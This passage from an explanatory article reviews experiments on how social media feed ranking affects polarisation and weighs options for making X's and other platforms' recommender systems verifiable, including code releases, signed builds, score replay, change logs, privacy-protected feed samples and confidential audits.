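
People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to ranking. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits and got much the same results, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

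Their findings may explain why an earlier experiment, which tested only the effect of turning ranking off, detected no change in users' political attitudes. In 2020, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent less time on the apps and saw different political content.

### Moving posts in a live feed

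Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes the mix of authors, topics and posts all at once, so it can't show which of these affected people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to change one kind of post. *Science* published the final version in 2025. The extension worked like this:

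1. When someone opened X's For You feed in a desktop browser, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile.
3. In one experiment, the server moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds.
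4. The extension displayed the new order. Control groups saw the original order after the same delay of about three seconds.

The study lasted ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. They rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Moving hostile posts down raised the rating by 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding hostile posts lowered it by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). Either effect could therefore be close to zero, but opposite changes to the feed produced opposite results, which supports the finding. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so most were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

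Participants also reported less anger while scrolling when the extension moved hostile posts down, and more when it added them, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though they acknowledge that a larger study might detect small changes.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. It assigned 9,386 people either to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative raised posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and lowered insulting or outraged ones. Another added news from a politically mixed group of reliable sources.

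Across the five alternatives combined, an index of affective polarisation (dislike of the other party relative to one's own) fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on the 100-point warmth scale. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account of the study, calls this "a small change". The team tested ten main outcomes, so one could have looked significant by chance, but the polarisation result is more convincing because it resembles what Piccardi and colleagues found.

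The effect on time spent differed by platform. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that Stray, when asked why, said the team did not know. Stafford speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief. If so, X could have gained both time spent and goodwill by changing its weights. X's own experiments would test that better than an extension that only some desktop users installed.

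Participants who saw the alternative feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The feeds that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes accounted for most of this difference. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could reduce polarisation by more than their extension did, because it could also change the feed on phones and people who post would adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but the study couldn't test it, because an extension on a few thousand computers gives people no reason to change what they post.

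### Building the whole feed

On Bluesky, researchers can write their own ranking systems. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, William Brady and colleagues built three feeds and assigned 2,000 US users to them for the eight weeks around the November 2024 election. One feed was chronological, and another favoured posts likely to attract engagement. The third ranked toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher, and limited the reach of people who posted more than five times in a day.

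Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Its users also came to think that their own side disliked the other party more, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

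The experiment avoids one of the biggest problems with studying X, because the researchers knew every rule in all three feeds. But it shows only what their version of engagement ranking did, and X or Facebook might rank the same posts differently. The third feed showed people fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed, but the researchers designed it to do so. The effects on users' perceptions are more informative, because the researchers did not build those into the feeds.

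Platforms also can't learn from the study whether a feed would have driven people away, because participants had to log in twice a day and like, share or write something at least three times a week. The researchers could still ask whether people enjoyed the feed.

### When the platform changes the feed

A study of X or Facebook describes the feed the company ran during the study period. After the 2020 US election, Facebook took temporary emergency measures to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not account for these measures when they compared Facebook's ranked and chronological feeds in an article on exposure to misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) point out this omission in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* and show that the measures reduced the amount of misinformation people saw.

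Temporary changes to ranking can reverse a study's result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Facebook's usual ranked feed contains 12 misleading posts per 1,000 and the chronological feed contains 10, so ranking adds two. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's figure to eight during a study, researchers will find that ranking removes two. That result is correct for those weeks, but anyone who applies it to Facebook's usual feed will wrongly conclude that ranking reduces misleading posts.

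Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair when a platform changes its ranking, but it doesn't keep measurements of the feed up to date. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people for their experiment on X between July 7 and August 14, 2024. If X changed its ranking during that time, the change would have reached both the treatment and control groups. But the study's estimate that hostile posts made up about a tenth of the feed might have been out of date a month later.

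Milli and colleagues collected tweets for their study in the month when Twitter's engineers had reportedly multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, so their results may partly reflect an unusual few weeks. The study soon became harder to repeat, because they had used Twitter's data interface to fetch the chronological tweets. According to a timeline posted by a Slashdot commenter, the company restricted free academic access the next month and had removed it completely by late June.

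Epstein and colleagues published their data in August 2026, almost two years after collecting it. To explain why replies might matter so much, they cited X's 2023 weights, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. X had not published newer figures by the time they collected the feeds, so the ratio may already have changed.

When the study appeared, Nikita Bier responded that X had fixed the problem the month before with its boost for friends' posts. He called it a "15x boost" to the reply predictor and said it had cut rage bait by an order of magnitude, 404 Media reported. In the published code, the boost multiplies the reply weight by four, not 15. Bier did not say how X defined or measured rage bait. Outsiders could check the claim by collecting feeds again and labelling them as in 2024, but they would have no sample from June 2026, just before the change, unless someone had kept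 one.

### The jump in Musk's reach

On July 13, 2024, Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias*, found that engagement with Musk's posts jumped at about that time. According to figures quoted on Slashdot, views rose 138% and retweets 238%. Some people took this as evidence that X had changed its ranking to favour its owner.

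A commenter on Slashdot objected that the endorsement was major news, so people would have paid more attention to Musk's posts under any ranking system.

Views of Musk's posts rose to 2.38 times their earlier level and retweets to 3.38 times, so retweets per view rose by about 42%. If X had simply shown the posts to more people, that rate would probably have fallen, because the extra viewers would on average have been less interested than the original ones. The rise suggests that readers' behaviour changed too, as we would expect from the news explanation, but it doesn't rule out that X also boosted the posts.

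The ranking system could also have increased Musk's reach without anyone at X changing a setting, because a model trained on the surge of reposts would have predicted more of them.

Researchers could compare Musk's account with others that were suddenly in the news that week. If their views rose as sharply as his, a special boost would seem less likely. But no other account closely matches that of a platform's owner as he endorses a presidential candidate. A dated record of changes to X's ranking would be far more useful, but X published none for July 2024, and the code it released in August 2026 belongs to a newer system. Without such a record, outsiders can't rule out either a deliberate boost or a surge of interest.

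### From effects to causes

Suppose hostile posts have risen from 10% to 15% of what volunteers see in their feeds. The news might have become more divisive, staff might have raised the weight on replies, or a retrained model might have begun to predict more replies to hostile posts.

Researchers could largely separate the effects of the news from those of ranking by assigning some people to a chronological feed and comparing them with people who used the ranked feed during the same weeks, because both groups would live through the same events. They still couldn't tell whether the platform had given replies more weight or switched to a new prediction model, since either change could put the same posts at the top.

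Researchers can better identify why feeds changed when they know what the platform changed and when. For example, X's bonus for mutual follows applies to original posts but not to reposts. With feed samples from before and after the July 2026 change, researchers could check whether mutuals' original posts had become more common relative to the same people's reposts. If so, the bonus would be a likely cause. Without knowing about the bonus, they would have had little reason to make that comparison.

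It is even harder for outsiders to learn what a company intended. A company might give replies a high weight to encourage conversation and get arguments instead, but its feed could look exactly the same if it had wanted arguments. Outsiders can learn what staff knew only from documents or from the staff themselves. Responding to Epstein and colleagues, Bier wrote that X had been "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", but didn't say how long the company had known before it changed the formula. No sample of X's feeds could show that.

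## What should platforms publish?

A dated record of X's settings might have shown whether the company boosted Musk's posts in July 2024, which a copy of its current code can't show. Each kind of disclosure lets readers check some things but not others, so a useful way to judge any proposal is to ask what readers could check with it that they can't check now.

*A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) sorts the options into documentation, data, code and research. *Maximal Transparency for Online Recommender Systems*, a philosophy article, gives two reasons for wanting transparency: platforms may use people's data for purposes other than recommending posts, and ranking systems may be biased against some of the people they affect. A table of ranking weights would not reveal other uses of data and might not reveal bias.

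### Code and ranking weights

X's managers make the broadest case for publishing code. In the August 2026 statement Hutchinson quotes, the company said it wanted people to find out for themselves "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content". Musk said X wanted criticism that would improve its recommendations, and X's Keith Coleman hoped outsiders would submit better code.

Readers learned things from the code that a table of weights would not have shown. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blogger's reading of the August release, traces how X detects coordinated spam in replies. A language model picks out suspicious replies, and ordinary code then confirms or discards each finding. But the system doesn't check threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from government accounts and from accounts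 with a high internal reputation score. X didn't mention these policy choices in its announcement.

Critics object that the published code leaves out the part of the system where bias is most likely. Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher in Hamburg, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that X no longer needs to write a political preference into its code, because the ranking model can learn one from users' reactions. Suppose the model predicts a 1% chance of a reply to a calm post and a 3% chance for an insulting one. With a reply weight of 5 for both posts, the insulting post gains 0.10 points more, entirely because of the model's predictions.

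Wiedemann also believes that the model favours right-wing populists because their posts draw more angry reactions. X's code isn't enough to confirm or refute this. Wiedemann's claim that Twitter's earlier code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts is weaker, since Messing found that the "author_is_elon" label only measured how changes affected his posts.

Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that X's releases give "a pretense that they're being transparent" because nobody can use them for an audit. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of the rest of the code. Both spoke before X published its weights in August. Publishing them addressed one complaint, but X still hasn't released the live model or its training data. The demonstration model in the repository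 is about three gigabytes, and X's documentation describes the live one only as larger.

The 2023 release drew similar criticism. A former Twitter executive called it "completely dishonest" to publish the algorithm without the data, but also said that Twitter could not possibly release its training data (Robison, 2023, *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*). If so, the complaint is about what the company claimed for the release, and a platform could address it by stating plainly what people can't learn from the code.

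### Does the published code match what runs?

Nobody outside X can confirm that its servers run the code in its public repository. Messing saw no sign in 2023 that the published parts were fake. But X's May 2026 release was missing files that the code needed to run, so it could not have been an exact copy of the live system.

A platform's published settings are harder to trust than its published code. A Slashdot commenter expected X's general codebase to be genuine but not "the 'levers' that can be pushed on an operational system". Twitter kept its 2023 weights outside its main code, so a reviewer could have had the wrong weights even after confirming that the code was genuine.

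In July 2026, Musk promised that X would invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matched the published code, as Hutchinson reported. Later that month, he said the audit would come in August. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 noted in *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) that X had not named any auditors or explained how the audit would work. No public report of a completed review seems to have followed.

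The most direct way for reviewers to check whether the published settings are the ones in use is to visit the company, choose feed requests at random and see which code and settings handled each one. If 1% of requests used unpublished settings, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If unpublished settings affected only one request in a thousand, reviewers would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. X could still change its settings after the reviewers left, so they would have to return without notice.

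X could also use signed builds to let people continuously check what it is running. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different hash. If X published its code so that anyone could compile it into an identical program, outsiders could calculate the program's hash. Secure hardware on X's servers could then sign a statement giving the hash of the running program, which outsiders could compare with their own. The hash would have to cover the weights and switches as well as the program. X would also need to publish several valid hashes at a time, because it runs many experiments at once.

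Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes something similar for AI models. SpaceXAI, one of Musk's companies, invited Tang to help with the release of X's feed code. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, warns that releasing "the running weights alone", apparently meaning the model's learned parameters, could help fraudsters and would not identify which system X had released. Tang's plan has three steps:

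1. The company publishes a hash for each version of a model it puts into use.
2. It tests that version inside secure hardware, which keeps a complete record that nobody can alter.
3. It deposits an identical copy with a third party, to be opened on a date set in advance. Outsiders can then check the copy against the hash and repeat the tests.

Before that date, the platform could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the model. These proofs take far more computing than running the model, so the platform could realistically prove only a small sample of its predictions.

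#### Replaying a feed

A third method is to recalculate the scores for a feed that someone has already seen. On request, X would give readers a record of each post they were shown, with the model's predictions, any multipliers and the final score. The reader, or a program written by someone else, would put the predictions and multipliers into the published formula and compare the result with the recorded score.

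Suppose the record for a post from an unfollowed account shows a predicted 8% chance of a like and 0.4% chance of a reply, with every other prediction at zero. Under X's August weights, the weighted sum is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, and the 0.75 multiplier lowers it to 0.045. If the recorded score is 0.090, some step has doubled that result, and X would have to explain which one.

X could hide a boost from this check by inflating the predictions instead. Researchers could look for this by comparing the predictions with what people then did. If X predicted a 1% chance of a reply each time it showed one author's posts, 20,000 showings should produce about 200 replies, give or take 28. If only 100 arrived, the predictions for that author would be much too high. The error could be unintentional, so researchers would have to check whether X made the same error for similar authors.

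Replay doesn't require X to publish its model, but it carries some commercial risk, because a rival that gathered millions of these records could train a model to imitate X's predictions.

### Configuration without code

Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that how a platform configures its algorithm matters more to the public than the code. The configuration includes the models' input signals and the definition of engagement, meaning which actions count and how much. Narayanan calls it "an essential element of transparency".

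In January 2026, X published code but withheld the weights "for security reasons". A table of the weights, even without the code, would have shown whether replies counted for more than likes.

Comparing tables from different years can also reveal a change of direction. Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's 2023 formula included no prediction of whether a reader would pause on a post, because rewarding such passive behaviour promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at. X's August 2026 formula does reward viewing time.

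A table of weights would be more useful if it also listed the average predicted probability of each action, because X sets its weights partly to adjust for how often people take each action. Outsiders could then tell whether a platform had raised a weight to give an action more influence or only to compensate for the action becoming rarer. The averages would reveal nothing about any individual.

Even a complete table of ranking weights would not show what is in people's feeds. Stray and colleagues point out that users might see little of one type of content even if a platform gives it a high weight, because exposure also depends on how much of it other people produce.

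A general table also can't show why one person saw one post. One option is to give each user individual explanations, such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" A good explanation would list the interests the platform has inferred about the person and the actions that led to each inference. Explaining why an expected post didn't appear would also help. If a user learns that a friend's post lost most of its score because the friend had posted four times that day, the user can check this against the published penalty for repeated authors.

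### Change logs

A table of current weights doesn't show what the weights were last spring. According to Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, advocacy groups have suggested that platforms keep a public log of major changes, including technical adjustments, new features and new policies. The table below shows what an entry could contain, using X's boost for mutual follows as an example.

| Part of the entry | What it is for | X's boost for mutual follows |
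|---|---|---|
| Dates | Choosing which feeds to compare | July 2026 |
| Aim | Judging whether the change worked | More posts from friends and less hostile replies |
| Old and new values | Checking the published formula | Reply weight up from 5 to 20 for mutuals' original posts |
| Share of users | Telling a test from a full launch | "Rolling out", with no percentage in the published record |
| Measured effect | Learning what the change did | Reportedly 1.8% more original posts and 0.13% less time on X |

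People had to piece this entry together from Nikita Bier's announcement, which, as quoted by Social Media Today, gave the aim but no numbers, and from the code, which contains the values. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls this the only change that X's repository documents from end to end. A fuller entry would add the size of the test, the confidence intervals and any harm, such as feeds filling up with the same few friends.

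X's repository is a partial log for everything else. GitHub keeps each published version, so readers can compare them, which is how Mick found four changes to the weight on "not interested". But the history can have large gaps. A copy from May 2026 contains only three commits (saved sets of changes). X added a dated note on what was new, but a setting could have changed and changed back between releases without leaving a trace.

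The repository also shows when X published a change, which may not be when users got it. A new number in a file comes with no explanation of why staff chose it or what effect it had. In January, Musk promised developer notes, according to PPC Land, and these would fill most of these gaps if they had the five parts above.

A log should cover retraining and emergency measures, which would be easy to leave out. For retraining, it should record when a new model goes live and how far its average predictions differ from the old model's. For emergency measures, one suggestion in the menu is that platforms disclose when they are operating under "break-glass" conditions, for example during an election. If Facebook had kept such a log in 2020, researchers comparing its feeds after the US election would have known that the ranked feed was not in its usual state.

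Publishing a log carries the same risk of gaming as publishing the weights it lists. A platform could publish entries a month late, which would still serve researchers and regulators but give authors less time to exploit each setting. Entries on spam defences could give the date, aim and effect but omit the exact rule.

### Samples of what people see

Outsiders need to know what people see in their feeds to learn what a ranking system does. Researchers currently have to recruit volunteers to find out, as they did for the study described in Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*. A platform could instead draw a random sample of feeds every week, including those of people who use only the phone app, and keep the samples for later comparison.

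Samples would let readers test claims that a table of weights can't prove or disprove, such as Bier's claim that the boost for mutual follows had sharply reduced rage bait.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani list what researchers most often ask for: reliable historical data, the number of people who saw each item as well as the number who reacted, and records that follow anonymous users over time. The records of individual users are the riskiest to publish, because a few weeks of a person's feed, like a history of their likes, could be distinctive enough to identify them.

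Platforms can reduce the risk by publishing totals and adding random noise to them. Differential privacy is a formal version of this approach. It guarantees that including any one person's data hardly changes the chance of any published result:

chance of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it

The platform chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. For a count of people, the platform achieves this by adding noise with an average size of 1 ÷ ε, or 10 people. If 20,000 people in a sample saw a post that breaks the rules, an error of 10 doesn't matter. If the count is 12 people in a small region, the noise can hide the answer completely. Small groups are therefore the hardest to study this way, though outsiders often most want to examine their experience.

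The protection also weakens when the same person is sampled repeatedly. If someone were in all 52 weekly samples, the guarantee for the year would weaken to ε = 5.2, and including that person could make a result up to 181 times as likely. Drawing different people each week avoids most of this problem, but researchers then can't follow the same users over time. A platform could publish the noisy totals and let approved researchers study complete feeds on its own secure computers.

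Outsiders also need a way to check that a sample is complete. After long delays, Facebook gave academics a large dataset on shared links, but it turned out to be missing about half of the company's US users. Researchers could compare an official sample with feeds donated by volunteers. If the volunteers saw three times as many hostile posts as similar people in the official sample, researchers would need to find out why.

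### Test results, including harms

A platform's A/B tests can show what a change caused, which neither code nor feed samples can do alone. According to Narayanan, understanding a feed requires knowing its configuration, its models, and how users and the algorithm influence each other. Learning about that influence takes experiments, which companies already run. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani note that the results sometimes appear in conference papers or leaks but rarely in announcements.

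A platform that chose which results to publish could make almost any change look good. In an invented example, a higher reply weight raises replies by 2%, lowers time spent by 0.1% and raises reports of harassment by 3%. The company could announce the increase in replies and leave out the other two results. To prevent this, it could register each large test before it starts, with a list of the outcomes it will measure, and then publish the results for all of them. Readers would then notice if one were missing.

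The results would need confidence intervals too, so that readers could tell whether a change was harmless or the test was too small to detect the harm. They would also need separate figures for different groups of users, because an average can hide harm to some of them, as it did in Pinterest's test.

With these records, a reader could see whether a company had launched a change despite evidence of harm. Because that could embarrass the company, it might respond by measuring less, for example by not counting harassment reports. Regulators or an industry body could set a short list of harms to measure in every large test, though many effects on well-being are too small for a single test to detect.

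The figures would still come from the company. In 2022 Twitter was working with OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation, on releasing protected data so that anyone could repeat some of its internal studies. Platforms could also let outside researchers design their own experiments, since a company's tests cover only the questions its staff thought to ask. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani consider this essential because many of the most pressing questions are about cause and effect.

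### Confidential access for auditors

Some material, such as trained models, complete user histories and spam rules, is too private or too easy to exploit to publish, but an auditor could examine it in confidence. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani describe auditors who could read internal code and settings, monitor the system over time and analyse user data in a "clean room", a secure environment from which they can take results but not the data. They argue that good audits could bring most of the benefits of open code and data without making either public.

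Auditors could test whether X's learned model favors one political side, as its critics have asked. They could give the live model thousands of pairs of posts that differ only in political direction and compare its predictions. Any difference would show how large an advantage the model gives one side, but it would not prove that anyone at X intended a bias, since readers may respond more to that side.

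However, the company could adjust its system to pass if it sees the auditors' test posts, and it could lose control of its model if it hands that over instead. Auditors of AI models face the same problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 report by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and colleagues on "double blind" evaluation, which hides the model from the tester and the questions from the company. Trask and colleagues ran a live test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model. Nobody appears to have tried this on a feed, where the model also needs each reader's history, so an auditor would have to protect that data too.

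The public can't check a confidential audit directly. A reader who learns only that X passed has to trust the auditor instead of X, and X may be paying the auditor. The auditor could publish its questions, the dates covered, its methods and a list of any material the company refused to provide. A later auditor can test a claim like "We checked 3,000 random requests in March and found unpublished settings in none", but not one like "X's algorithm is fair".

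EU law already requires the largest platforms to undergo audits, but in 2022 Stray, Thorburn and Bengani knew of no good example of a completed audit of a recommender system. They added that many harms can be assessed only through experiments, which go beyond what people usually mean by an audit.

### How the options compare

The options are more useful together, because each can expose errors in another. Suppose a platform's log records that it halved its reply weight on March 3, and the platform reports that this cut hostile posts by 20% in a test. Feed samples from February and April should show a similar fall, unless the news changed too. If they show no fall, either the test result or the log is probably wrong.

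No platform has tried all of these options, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Option | Cost to the platform | Gaming risk | Privacy risk | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and ranking weights | High, since staff must separate the code from internal systems | Moderate, or high if it includes spam rules | Low without the trained model | The formula, filters and exemptions, if the code is what runs |
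| Signed builds | High | Little beyond that of the published code | Low | That the servers use the published code and settings |
| Score records for replay | Moderate to high | Moderate | Low if only the reader receives them | That scores follow the formula, and whether predictions match behaviour |
| Configuration alone | Low | Moderate | Very low | Which actions count, and how much compared with others |
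| Change log | Low to moderate | Moderate, or lower with a delay | Very low | When and why a setting changed, and for how many people |
| Feed samples | Moderate to high | Low | High for individual feeds, low for noisy totals | What people saw, and whether it changed |
| A/B test results | Moderate | Low | Low for large groups | What the company knew about a change's benefits and harms |
| Confidential audit | High | Low | Moderate, depending on security | Only what the auditor reports |
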